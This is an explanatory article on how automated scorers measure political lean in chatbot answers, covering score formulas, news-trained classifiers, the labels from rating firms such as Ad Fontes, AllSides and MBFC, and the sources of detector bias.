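# Measuring political bias in language model answers with automated bias scorers

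## What a political bias scorer is and what its number can mean

A political bias scorer is a program that gives a text a label or number for its lean, meaning the side of a stated political spectrum that the text favours. Most published work uses the American spectrum, from left through centre to right. Researchers built the early scorers to study newspapers and news sites. They now also use scorers on the answers of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which are built on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to generate text by training on very large amounts of text.

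The older way to measure a chatbot's politics is to give it a political quiz made for people. For Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave two such quizzes to seven chatbots. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had moved clearly to the right on one quiz since earlier tests, but the other still classed it as an "establishment liberal". *The Neutral Mask* (2026) gives a broader reason to distrust quiz results. A model that must agree or disagree with a statement cannot reply that there are arguments on both sides, so the lean it shows may come from the quiz format. Scoring free-text answers avoids this problem, but it requires building a scorer, which can have errors and a slant of its own.

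*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, reports that between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the pollster asks. Shortly before the 2026 midterms, McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Conservatives accuse mainstream chatbots of liberal bias, while liberals accuse the companies behind them of courting the Trump administration. Brookings researchers think both complaints have merit.

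The dispute reached federal purchasing in July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order directs agency heads to buy only LLMs that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires LLMs to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such a dogma. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into the outputs unless the user prompts for those judgments or can readily see them.

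The main implementing guidance is *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a December 2025 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). New solicitations for LLMs must include contract terms on the two principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB decides otherwise. At a minimum, agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, user guides and a channel for complaints. Agencies may also request an enhanced tier of information, which includes results of bias tests, such as tests on pairs of politically opposed prompts. Neither the order nor the memo sets a metric or a pass mark.

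A later Pentagon memo, dated 20 October 2026, supplies contract templates and states that compliance is mandatory, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has also drafted its own clause, and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* gives 3 August 2026 as the deadline for comments on the revised version. The lack of an agreed measure of neutrality has led to two nearly opposite complaints. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, and its coalition partners object that nobody has defined "ideological neutrality", so a government that applies its own benchmarks would have wide discretion over who complies. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, worries that OMB's memo lets vendors evaluate themselves.

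### From one answer to one number

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether Congress should raise income tax on the highest earners, and the chatbot gives this (invented) answer:

> Raising the top rate would bring in money for schools and hospitals and narrow the gap between the richest households and the rest. The extra cost would fall on people who can afford it. Some economists warn that higher rates may discourage investment.

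A scorer with three classes converts the words into numbers and computes one raw score per class, say 0.92 for left, 0.41 for centre and 0 for right. The usual last step, the softmax function, raises the constant *e* to each raw score and divides each result by their sum. Here that means 2.5, 1.5 and 1.0, each divided by 5.0, which gives probabilities of 0.50 left, 0.30 centre and 0.20 right. The signed score then compresses the three probabilities into one number between −1 and +1:

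signed score = P(right) − P(left) = 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30

A score of −0.30 is the probability that a text is right-wing minus the probability that it is left-wing. It mixes how far the text leans with how confident the scorer is, so it can't be read as a position on a left-right scale. A mildly left-wing text can score −0.90 if it closely resembles the left-wing training examples, and a radical one can score −0.10 if its style is unfamiliar. The formula also leaves out the centre probability. A text with left, centre and right probabilities of 0, 1 and 0 scores zero, and so does a text with 0.50, 0 and 0.50, although the first is classified as centrist and the second is evenly split between left and right. Averaging can also hide bias, because a chatbot that scores −0.60 on half its answers and +0.60 on the other half gets an average of zero and appears neutral.

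How a scorer turns text into a number depends on the kind of scorer, and three kinds dominate. One is the news-trained classifier, which engineers train on articles that analysts have labelled by political lean or on articles that inherit their outlet's rating. It produces class probabilities like those above.

An LLM judge is a language model that receives an answer and instructions for rating it. The Algorithms+Elections Project used two, one from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and one from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Each rated answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the judge instead returns a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means very biased, so a result of 0.10 does not show which side the answer favoured. Zero is not a realistic target on that scale, since even the reference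 answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity score above it.

The remaining kind of scorer compares a text's vocabulary with that of party politicians. For *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) took two sets of 1,000 two-word phrases from speeches in the US Congress, one that Democrats use far more than Republicans ("gun violence", "minimum wage") and one that Republicans use far more than Democrats ("balanced budget", "southern border"). He then measured whether the phrase frequencies in chatbot text were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. As a check, he ran the phrase count on a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the results correlated at 0.80 with the ratings that the company AllSides gives those outlets. This is good evidence that the method works for outlets, but much weaker evidence that it works for a single answer, because a three-sentence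 text may contain one or two of the phrases or none. Rozado had each model generate thousands of policy recommendations before he counted the phrases.

### Five meanings of political bias

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition, though everything above assumes one. The term has at least five meanings, and the tax answer does well by some and badly by others.

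| Meaning of "bias" | What a tester checks | The tax answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | Which side the text favours | Fails mildly, at −0.30 |
| Loaded wording | Whether words praise or disparage where neutral ones exist | Passes |
| Leaving out one side's arguments | Whether each side's case appears, and with what weight | Passes on presence, fails on weight |
| Unequal treatment of mirrored requests | Whether the opposite request gets an equally good answer | Unknown until someone sends the opposite request |
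| Perceived slant | Whether readers think the text favours a side | Unknown until someone asks readers |

Political lean and loaded wording can easily occur without each other. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) illustrates loaded wording with the difference between police who "dispersed the crowd" and police who "crushed a mob". The tax answer contains no such wording, but most of its argument still supports one side. An answer that complained of greedy billionaires in one sentence and tax-hungry bureaucrats in the next would fail any check on wording, but its signed score would stay near zero.

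Omission is harder to test, because it comes in degrees. OpenAI calls it asymmetric coverage and counts it only where several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user has not asked for just one of them. *The Neutral Mask* reports that one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave neutral answers with several perspectives to all 84 of its prompts. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examines how much emphasis an answer gives to each argument it raises, and finds that all eight models in the study leaned left on economics and libertarian on social questions. The two papers tested different models and measured different things, and their findings are compatible, because an answer can mention both sides but give one of them the opening, the detail and the confident verbs. In a study by the Algorithms+Elections Project, 160 ChatGPT users put election questions to their own accounts. When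 the chatbot's memory of past conversations was switched on, answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources and attribute the slant to emphasis, which a check on wording alone would have missed.

A scorer that sees one text at a time cannot detect whether a model treats mirrored requests unequally, because that requires comparing at least two answers. Anthropic sends a model paired prompts, such as a request to argue for one party's healthcare policy and a request to argue for the other's, and a judge compares the depth, engagement and evidence of the two answers. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% on this measure of even-handedness, while only 46% of its answers acknowledged opposing views. Both results are possible because two equally vigorous one-sided essays count as even-handed, although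 each would fail a test of lean. Unequal treatment can also appear in refusals. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), refusals to argue against a position outnumber refusals to argue for it by 2.86 to 1. Whether such a gap helps the left or the right depends on which positions the testers chose.

Perceived slant is the slant that readers report seeing in an answer. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by the political scientist Andrew Hall, describes a survey in which a representative sample of Americans judged whether chatbot answers were slanted, and in which direction. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, though even Democrats saw it in three of the five major models. Trust depends on perceived slant, but readers may also perceive slant in a plain statement of fact, and Hall warns that neutrality and truth are different goals. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*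 (2026) defines neutrality as approval from people on opposing sides of an issue, and notes that an answer with no slant can still fail to win that approval.

To test how much the choice of definition affects bias ratings, Wessel and colleagues had 354 Americans and four LLMs rate news articles under randomly varied definitions. For political bias, they compared evaluative slant, selective coverage and interpretive framing. Switching between these moved the average human rating by at most 0.19 points on a six-point scale, but moved the LLMs' ratings by 0.37 to 0.76 points. For bias in language, where the definitions covered word choice, grammar and demeaning labels, even the average human rating moved by up to 0.84 points. So the definition matters most when the rater is a machine, as it is with automated bias scorers.

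### Checking a scorer against a reference

To check whether a scorer works, its builder needs ground truth, meaning reference judgements or facts that come from somewhere other than the scorer. Hall argues that contested political questions have no ground truth because no answer is objectively the unbiased one. Researchers instead use labels that people assigned under a stated procedure. A scorer's "accuracy" is therefore how well it reproduces those labels, including any flaws in them.

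Reliability is the degree to which the same text gets the same score again, or two raters agree on it. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users say it measures. A scorer that returned −0.30 for every text would be perfectly reliable but not valid, because its score wouldn't depend on the text. Wessel and colleagues report reliability as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree completely. People who rated the same article under the same definition reached 0.56 for political bias and only 0.17 for language.

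The LLMs in that study looked better because ratings by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.82, but the correlations between LLMs and people were only 0.26 to 0.51. Noise in the human ratings may explain some of that gap, since it limits how closely any judge can match them. Still, two judges can agree because they make the same error, and we can't detect that error by measuring their agreement.

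For labels, the standard tool is the confusion matrix, which sets the true classes against the classes that the scorer assigned. Take an invented reference set of 300 texts, with 100 in each class:

| | Scored left | Scored centre | Scored right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly left | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Truly centre | 40 | 55 | 5 |
| Truly right | 15 | 40 | 45 |

Accuracy is the share of texts on the diagonal, here 180 of 300, or 60%. How good that is depends on the chance level. Random guessing among equally common classes is right half the time with two classes and a third of the time with three. An accuracy of 60% would therefore be weak for a scorer that only separates left from right, but it is nearly double the chance level for this three-class scorer. Uneven classes also change the baseline. If 70 of every 100 texts are centrist, a scorer that labels every text "centre" reaches 70% accuracy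 with no ability to tell the classes apart.

The F1 score exposes that trick. For a given class, precision is the share of texts with that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of texts deserving the label that receive it. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the table, the left class has a precision of 80/135, or 0.59, and a recall of 0.80, which gives an F1 of 0.68. The right class has a precision of 45/55, or 0.82, but a recall of only 0.45, which gives an F1 of 0.58. The average F1 over all three classes, known as macro-F1, is about 0.60. The scorer that always answers "centre" has a macro-F1 of 0.27.

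Accuracy and F1 don't show whether a scorer's errors lean left or right, which is crucial for a claim about politics. The 300 texts are balanced by design, so an error-free scorer would label as many left as right. This scorer labels 135 left and 55 right. If each left label counts as −1, each centre label as 0 and each right label as +1, the scorer's average is −0.27, whereas the true average is zero.

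Real scorers do this too. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had LLMs classify news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they identified 19.2% of "Far Left" content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content. If a scorer with that pattern marks a chatbot's answers as left-leaning, the answers may well have been neutral.

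## How scorers are trained on news that analysts have rated

A classifier trained on labelled news learns to reproduce the labels, so the meaning of its score depends on how those labels were produced. For American news, they come mainly from Ad Fontes Media, AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC).

| | Ad Fontes Media | AllSides | MBFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What receives a rating | Articles and episodes, then outlets | Outlets and individual writers | Outlets |
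| Scale | −42 to +42 | −6 to +6, in five classes | −10 to +10, in seven classes |
| Who rates | One left, one centre and one right analyst | Balanced panels and public surveys | Researchers, under one primary editor |
| Published agreement or error | Analysts' spread about 3 points, AI error about 4 | None in its methodology | None in its methodology |

### How the three organisations reach a rating

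*Content Analysis Methodology Paper*, a white paper by Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues (2026), describes the Ad Fontes procedure. Three analysts, who identify as left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning, read an article separately and score it. A facilitator then shows them all three scores. If the scores are within eight points of each other, their average becomes the article's score. Otherwise, the analysts explain their reasoning and may change their scores. If the scores are still too far apart, the article goes to a second panel. For example, scores of −4, −10 and −16 span 12 points, so the analysts discuss them. If the first analyst then moves to −8, the scores span eight points and the article gets their average, −11.3.

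The analysts consider the political positions an article advocates, the language it uses, and the topics it covers or omits. The positions of current US elected officials define the scale, so the same article could receive a different score after the parties' positions change.

The company puts the standard deviation between its analysts, a measure of how widely their scores spread, at about three points. The white paper doesn't specify whether this figure comes from before or after the analysts' discussion. If it comes from after, it reveals little about how closely they agreed at first, because three scores within eight points of each other can't have a standard deviation above 4.6.

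In August 2023 Ad Fontes announced AI models trained on about 70,000 of these human-rated items. The models now score about 150,000 articles a day for business customers, while the public chart uses only human ratings, according to Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology*. The AI's scores differ from the analysts' by about four points on average. Otero and colleagues consider that quite accurate, given the three-point spread between people, but the spread is a standard deviation and the AI's error is an average difference. If human scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of three corresponds to an average difference of about 2.4 points, so the AI does noticeably worse than their comparison suggests. Otero, Von Wald and colleagues (2024) gave the same two figures in the December 2024 edition of the white paper. Analysts have rated 12,300 more items since then, but the reported error has not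 fallen, and it is unclear whether the company has retrained the models on those items.

Like accuracy, the average error doesn't show whether the errors favour one side. The models score only articles from outlets that Ad Fontes has already rated, so the figure doesn't show how accurate they would be on anything else. In the launch announcement, *Ad Fontes Media Debuts AI Technology to Rate News Sources*, Otero recommended combining human and AI ratings because "AI alone isn't accurate enough".

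AllSides rates the bias of outlets and writers. Its main method, the Editorial Review, uses a panel of six to nine people, with equal numbers from the left, centre and right. The panellists study an outlet individually, discuss it together, and then each give it a numerical rating. AllSides averages the ratings within each political group and then across the three groups, and the panel can replace the result only if everyone agrees. There is no formal rubric, because AllSides thinks a rubric would introduce its own bias. AllSides also surveys members of the public, who rate articles with the branding removed, and AllSides (2025) reports that 543 people took part in one survey. Each outlet's rating comes with a confidence level, but AllSides maintains that there is no "accurate" measure of media bias.

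An outlet's AllSides rating can change sharply. In a newer AllSides method, six reviewers score 15 headlines and seven articles without a group discussion. On the method's first use, in December 2025, AllSides (2026) moved The Bulwark, a news and opinion site, from Lean Right to Left. The reviewers largely agreed, with four placing the site in Left and two in Lean Left. Anyone who had labelled articles by outlet a month earlier would have labelled every Bulwark article "right". Old articles are especially likely to be mislabelled in this way. *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect* (2022) applied each outlet's current AllSides rating to all its articles, whatever their date, because the researchers had no history of the ratings.

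MBFC reviews at least ten headlines and five full stories per outlet, and its primary editor has the final say. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* gives the formula:

bias = 0.35 × economics + 0.35 × social values + 0.15 × news balance + 0.15 × editorials

An outlet that scores −2.5, −7.5, −5 and 0 on these gets about −4.3, which is "Left-Center". The economic and social views that an outlet promotes make up 70% of the rating, and the balance of its news reporting makes up only 15%. A scorer trained on news stories with these labels therefore has to predict something that the stories may hardly show. Researchers still use the ratings widely. Media Bias/Fact Check cites a 2026 count of 372 scholarly papers that mention or use it.

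### From rated articles to a working scorer

Much of this work still builds on two resources from before ChatGPT. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020) released a set of articles with AllSides labels. *POLITICS* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a language model of the same name, trained on 3.6 million news articles as a base for later scorers.

The Baly set originally had 34,737 articles from 73 outlets on 109 topics. AllSides shows coverage of the same events from the left, centre and right, so the three classes were fairly even, at 34.6%, 28.1% and 37.3%. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (Volf and Simko, 2025) reports 37,550 articles in the current version.

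To build a scorer, researchers first decide which articles to collect. Liu and colleagues kept only news about US politics. *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect* kept every category to avoid selection bias. When Volf and Simko later ran a detector for political content on that collection, it rejected about two thirds of the articles, and most of the rejected articles they checked were not about politics. Without a filter, a football report from a conservative outlet enters the training data as an example of right-wing writing.

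Next, each article is labeled with either its own rating or its outlet's. Builders who start from five classes usually merge them into three, so that Left and Lean Left both become "left". Baly and colleagues deleted authors' and outlets' names from the text, because a model could otherwise predict the label from a name like "Fox News" and ignore the rest of the article.

Duplicate articles can cause two problems. An article that appears in both the training and test data inflates the measured accuracy, because the model was trained on its label. And if a left-wing and a right-wing outlet print the same news-agency story, labelling articles by outlet gives identical text opposite labels. To find duplicates across datasets, Volf and Simko reduced texts to lower-case letters, without spaces or punctuation, and compared the titles, or the bodies where titles were missing.

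Long articles are also truncated, because the usual models accept at most 512 tokens, the word fragments into which they divide text. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias* (Trhlik and Stenetorp, 2024) puts a token at roughly four English characters, which makes 512 tokens about 350 words. Articles in the Baly set average 1,084 words, so the scorer receives about the first third of a typical article and misses any opposing argument near the end, although the label applies to the whole article. This may matter less than one would expect, because an older kind of network that Baly and colleagues tried with inputs of up to 1,024 tokens did best at 512. In *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite* (2026), which covers 2,550 outlets with MBFC labels, two of the models received only 128 tokens per text, or fewer than 100 words.

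The builders now fine-tune a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots. They start from a model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which has learned general English by filling in hidden words, and add a final layer that produces one raw score per class. For each training article, the program converts these scores into probabilities and computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did:

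loss = −ln P(correct class)

The invented tax answer has probabilities of 0.50 for left, 0.30 for centre and 0.20 for right. If it were a training article, the loss would be 0.69 with the label "left" and 1.61 with the label "right". The program adjusts the model's weights (BERT has 110 million) in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes through the training set several times.

Finally, the builders test the scorer on articles they held back from training. Baly and colleagues ran two tests on the same 1,200 articles from 12 outlets. The training data included other articles from those outlets in the first test but not in the second. The second test is much harder because recognising an outlet's style no longer helps. Builders can also split the data by date, so that the scorer trains on older news and is tested on newer news, or by story, so that no event appears in both the training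 and test data.

### What POLITICS adds

Liu and colleagues added a training stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning. They collected 3,689,229 political articles that 11 outlets had published between January 2000 and June 2021, and labelled each article with its outlet's political lean. They classed Daily Kos, HuffPost, CNN, The Washington Post and The New York Times as left; USA Today, AP and The Hill as centre; and The Washington Times, Fox News and Breitbart as right. They then cut the collection to 2.3 million articles, so that each side contributed about equally, and grouped articles from different outlets that covered the same story within a few days.

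The new training stage compares three articles at a time. The first, called the anchor, might be a Fox News report on a Senate vote. The second, the positive, comes from the same side (a Breitbart report on that vote), and the third, the negative, comes from the opposite side (a CNN report on it). The model converts each article into a list of numbers, which acts as a point in space, and the loss depends on the distances *d* between the points:

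loss = max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + margin)

If the distances are 0.8 and 0.6 and the margin is 0.5, the loss is 0.7. Training lowers the loss by pulling the Breitbart report towards the Fox News report and pushing the CNN report away, until the second distance exceeds the first by at least the margin. Since all three articles cover one event, the topic can't explain the difference between them. A second loss of the same form uses the anchor outlet's articles on other stories as negatives, which discourages the model from relying on phrases peculiar to one outlet. The model also continues to train on filling in hidden words, and names and emotive words are hidden more often than others.

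POLITICS doesn't output a lean until someone fine-tunes it on labelled texts. After fine-tuning, it beat the baseline models on eight of 11 tasks, which included congressional speeches and tweets as well as news. But neither of the model's comparisons includes centrist news, because the anchors and the articles it compares them with come only from left and right outlets.

Later researchers built on both resources. Trhlik and Stenetorp fine-tuned POLITICS and a large version of RoBERTa on the Baly set plus translated German news, then used the resulting scorers on 56,700 articles written by language models. Volf and Simko used 12 datasets, including the Baly set and a sample from Liu and colleagues. Seven of the 12 rely on AllSides for their labels. Those seven are not independent tests of a scorer, because any peculiarity in AllSides's judgements affects all of them. Researchers probably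 depend on AllSides partly because they can use its ratings for free, whereas Ad Fontes charges for its full data.

### Labels for articles or for outlets

Outlet-level labels are popular because reading and labelling each article takes time. *DpgMedia2019* (2019), a Dutch dataset, has more than 100,000 articles labelled by publisher and only 776 labelled by readers. Labelling by publisher assumes that partisan publishers print more partisan articles. That is surely true on average, but a scorer that rates texts one at a time needs labels that are accurate for individual articles.

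Baly and colleagues found that 1,080 of their 34,737 articles, or 3.11%, had a different label from their outlet. Volf and Simko cite this figure and call the inaccuracy of giving articles their outlet's label acceptable, but it is doubtful that the figure measures that inaccuracy.

Baly and colleagues describe their labels as judgements of individual articles, but AllSides' published methodology describes ratings of outlets and writers, with separate ratings for some opinion pages. If most articles in the set carry their outlet's rating, article labels will nearly always match outlet labels, and the exceptions may be mostly articles by columnists who have their own ratings.

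An experiment in *Whose Side Are You On?* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra, 2025) supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified news articles from different pieces of information. Given only the outlet's name, it matched 88% of the AllSides labels. Adding the article's title and body lowered this to 72%, and the body alone gave 44%. On Ad Fontes articles, which analysts had read one by one, the name alone gave 80%, and adding the title and body raised this to 86%. This is the pattern to expect if the AllSides labels mostly describe outlets and the Ad Fontes labels describe articles.

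People who judge articles one at a time also find far more variation within an outlet. *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020) reports that annotators rated 300 articles from Fox News, The New York Times and HuffPost as 75 right, 144 centre and 81 left. The outlet labels that Liu and colleagues used would class all 300 as left or right, contradicting the human label for at least 48% of them. Other annotators might label fewer articles centre, and other outlets might be more uniform, but 3% still looks much too low as an estimate of how often an outlet's label is wrong for an article.

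These errors can make scorers less accurate. In a 2019 competition to detect extremely partisan news, entrants could train on 754,000 articles with outlet-level labels and on part of a set of 1,273 that people had labelled by hand. According to Baly and colleagues, all the top systems did best when they ignored the larger set. The gains from POLITICS show that outlet labels are still useful, but the evidence favours using them only for pretraining. A few hundred articles that people have read and labelled are more useful than outlet labels for fine-tuning, and especially for testing.

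### Classes, scales and the missing "mixed" label

Ad Fontes places articles on a scale, which researchers often divide into classes. Haroon and colleagues divide it at −14 and +14, so an article at −13 counts as neutral and one at −15 as liberal, even though analysts routinely differ by more than two points. Articles at −15 and −40 also get the same label. The width of the centre is a choice too, and it takes up about a sixth of the AllSides scale, a fifth of MBFC's and, with these cuts, a third of Ad Fontes's.

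Training on classes also ignores the order of the political spectrum, because the fine-tuning loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct class. If an article is labelled "left" and the model gives "left" a probability of 0.50, the loss is 0.69 whether the other 0.50 goes to "centre" or to "right", though "right" is a much larger political error. The labels don't record how far left an article is, either.

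A scorer that predicts points on a scale avoids both problems, but its middle scores can be ambiguous. When a text gives few clues, predicting near the middle usually keeps the average error low, so a score of zero may mean either that the text is centrist or that it has too few clues to place. A scale still seems the better choice for comparing chatbots, whose answers may differ only slightly, provided that the builder can get article-level ratings and reports the error in points.

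Neither format has a separate label for a text that argues for both sides. Volf and Simko note that such a text might need a "mixed" class, which their three-class scheme lacks. The middle category is a poor substitute because it covers different kinds of text. On the Ad Fontes scale, an article can score near zero because it takes a centrist position, balances partisan arguments, reports facts plainly or has nothing to do with politics. In the Baly set, "centre" means a centrist ideology and excludes articles that merely lack political bias.

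A chatbot answer may give the strongest case for a tax rise and then the strongest case against it. Such an answer isn't left, right or centrist in Baly's sense, but the scorer's three probabilities must still add up to one. The result may depend on which side's vocabulary fills more of the text, or on whether the even tone resembles a centrist newspaper. A scorer for newspapers can often do without a mixed class, but chatbots frequently give two-sided answers. A builder who wants to recognise these answers has to collect new labels, because the raters never recorded the distinction and merging or splitting the old classes can't recover it.

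## How a scorer acquires a slant of its own

Detector bias is a scorer's systematic error towards one political side. It can come from the labels, if the people who rated the news put the political centre in the wrong place. It can also come from training, if the model learns to recognise something other than politics. Two models trained on the same articles and labels can lean in opposite directions.

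### Where raters put the centre

A scorer learns where the political centre is from the ratings given to its training articles. Suppose a rating firm leans slightly left and labels mildly left-wing reporting as "centre". A scorer trained on those labels will score mildly left-wing text near zero and tend to score neutral text as slightly right-wing, so it will understate any left-wing lean in a chatbot. Conservatives who distrust the rating firms should therefore expect chatbots to be even further left than news-trained scorers suggest.

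The Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative group that monitors the press, accuses Ad Fontes of favouring the left. NewsBusters' *OpenAI Chatbot CAUGHT Touting Legacy Media, So-Called Media Ratings Firms Ad Fontes* (2024) gives MRC's main figures as an average score of 64% for left-leaning outlets and 32% for right-leaning ones. The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, presents the 64% as a share of left-wing outlets, so two sympathetic accounts differ on what MRC measured. The figures concern reliability, which Ad Fontes scores separately from political lean. The gap could mean that Ad Fontes's analysts are unfair to right-wing outlets or that those outlets are less reliable, and MRC's figures don't show which. They are therefore weak evidence about where Ad Fontes puts the political centre.

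Mediaite's *Major Digital News Outlets Ranked* gives the company's lean scores for ABC News (−3.92), CBS News (−2.91) and the Associated Press (−2.37), all in the "Middle" class, and for NBC News (−6.14) and CNN.com (−6.92), both in "Skews Left". A conservative who considers ABC left-wing could accept its score and still object to the "Middle" label. A scorer trained only on the classes learns ABC's reporting as an example of the centre. Haroon and colleagues used a wider centre, in which an article with CNN.com's average score would also count as neutral.

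Ad Fontes replies that its panels are politically balanced. Otero, writing for Poynter, a journalism institute, concedes that critics were right to call her early chart biased, because she was biased herself. She then recruited analysts from the left, right and centre, trained the first 20 in 2019, and found that their scores were highly consistent. Ad Fontes Media's *The Left and Right Agree We're Biased* says the company also gets unfriendly coverage from the left, including from the online show The Young Turks.

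Complaints from both sides are poor evidence of balance. A left-wing show and a right-wing watchdog would both object to many charts, including some that are well off centre. Consistent scores don't prove balance either. The Daily Wire questions Otero's claim that reviewers agree on an outlet's score "99% of the time", but high agreement is less surprising when analysts discuss large gaps between their scores. They also all learned the same rubric, and a slanted rubric would produce consistent, slanted scores.

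The panel's balance is a better argument, but it depends on the left-leaning and right-leaning analysts having equally strong slants. If an article belongs at zero and the left-leaning analyst gives it +4, the centrist 0 and the right-leaning analyst −4, their average is correct. If the right-leaning analyst is a moderate who gives it −1, the average rises to +1. Analysts choose their own political label, so one person's "right-leaning" may be much milder than another's.

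AllSides bases some of its ratings on larger groups of people. Its *February 2023 Blind Bias Survey* (2023) had 1,125 participants, of whom 403 placed themselves on the left, 402 on the right and 320 in the centre. The survey aims to capture the average judgement of ordinary people, so the centre is wherever participants, on average, see no slant. That definition is defensible, but Ad Fontes ties its scale to the positions of elected officials, so the two centres can differ when the public and its politicians disagree. *Do You Think It's Biased?* (2021) quotes AllSides' description of a quicker method, common for initial ratings, in which one or more editors review an outlet and come to a general conclusion.

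Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) also object to MBFC because its ratings are one person's opinions. In *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, they point out that Dave Van Zandt owns the site and makes all final decisions, and that its own disclaimer reads "not a tested scientific method". They found no paper that adequately explained this. Of the 32 most-cited papers that use MBFC, eight develop ways to detect misinformation, so Van Zandt's judgements can pass into automated systems whose users may not know of him.

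Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues also argue that the ratings build in the idea of a "liberal media", which American conservatives promoted from the 1950s onwards in response to critical coverage. If so, the ratings may wrongly label ordinary mainstream reporting as left of centre, and a scorer trained on those labels would exaggerate a chatbot's left-wing lean. If Ad Fontes put the centre too far left, the scorer would make the opposite error. However, the history of an idea can't establish that any particular rating is wrong. The objection to the procedure is stronger. Researchers who download MBFC's data get only an outlet's class, so they can't tell whether it narrowly missed the next one.

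### How far the raters agree

Rating firms mostly agree on the order of outlets from left to right. For *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence* (2024), an annotator rated 15 articles from each of eight outlets. The outlet averages correlated at 0.93 with Ad Fontes's scores and at 0.92 with those of Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), which were available for seven of the eight. In *Ad Fontes Media*, MBFC describes the Ad Fontes chart as generally "within the ballpark" of its own ratings.

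The correlation between two firms' ratings doesn't depend on where either firm puts the centre. If Ad Fontes moved every outlet five points to the left, its correlation with MBFC would stay the same, so a high correlation can't show that a firm doesn't lean left. In *LLMs Left, Right, and Center*, Hernandes and Corsi (2024) had GPT-4 rate news sites from their web addresses alone. It returned ratings for only about a third of the sites. These correlated at 0.89 with MBFC's ratings but were on average 0.08 points further left on a seven-point scale. The gap is small, and it would look the same whether GPT-4 leaned left or MBFC leaned right. Raters can also disagree about a single outlet. MBFC puts The Economist in the centre, AllSides and Ad Fontes put it slightly to the left, and GPT-4 puts it on the centre-right.

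Exact agreement is much lower. Rönnback, Emmery and Brighton (2025), in *Automatic large-scale political bias detection of news outlets*, found that MBFC and AllSides gave the same class to only 57% of the 293 sites that both had rated. Some of these disagreements disappear when a builder merges five classes into three, but the disagreement over The Economist remains because it crosses the border between centre and left.

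An alternative is to infer an outlet's lean from the people who share it. An earlier team had identified the Twitter accounts of registered Democrats and Republicans and collected the links that each group posted. Scores run from −1 for a site that only Democrats shared to +1 for a site that only Republicans shared. No analyst has to judge any content, which removes one source of slant. But the score describes an outlet's audience rather than its content, so a local paper in a heavily Democratic city could score well to the left without printing anything partisan. The method also assumes that people share what they agree with, although some share articles to mock them.

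Rönnback and colleagues sorted these scores into the same five classes and found that 46% matched MBFC's. Of the sites that came out as "least biased", MBFC had put 32 on the left and 14 on the right. The researchers consider the voter-based labels only slightly less reliable than human ones, because two human sources agree on only 57% of labels. That seems generous, since a program that calls every site "least biased" matches 45% of MBFC's labels in their test data, so 46% may be hardly better than a constant answer. On AUC, a measure on which such a program scores 50%, the voter-based labels reached 69% and AllSides 74%, so both contain real information.

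The researchers also trained models to predict each kind of label from the topics, tone and length of a site's articles. The best model matched 72% of MBFC's labels but only 58% of the voter-based ones, and the researchers attribute the lower figure to noise in the voter-based labels. A rater with a consistent slant can be easier to imitate than a fair but erratic one, so the higher match doesn't show that MBFC's labels are closer to the truth. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) appropriately uses the phrase "publisher-level reference labels" and avoids terms that imply objective correctness.

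### Learning the outlet instead of the politics

Even with perfect labels, a classifier can learn to recognise outlets instead of political bias. In the dataset of Baly and colleagues, 97% of articles have the same label as their outlet, so a model can predict the label from the outlet's house style while ignoring the politics. In a side experiment, they removed the names of outlets and authors from the text and trained BERT to identify which of 73 outlets had published each article. It was right for 80% of articles, compared with 10% for always naming the most common outlet.

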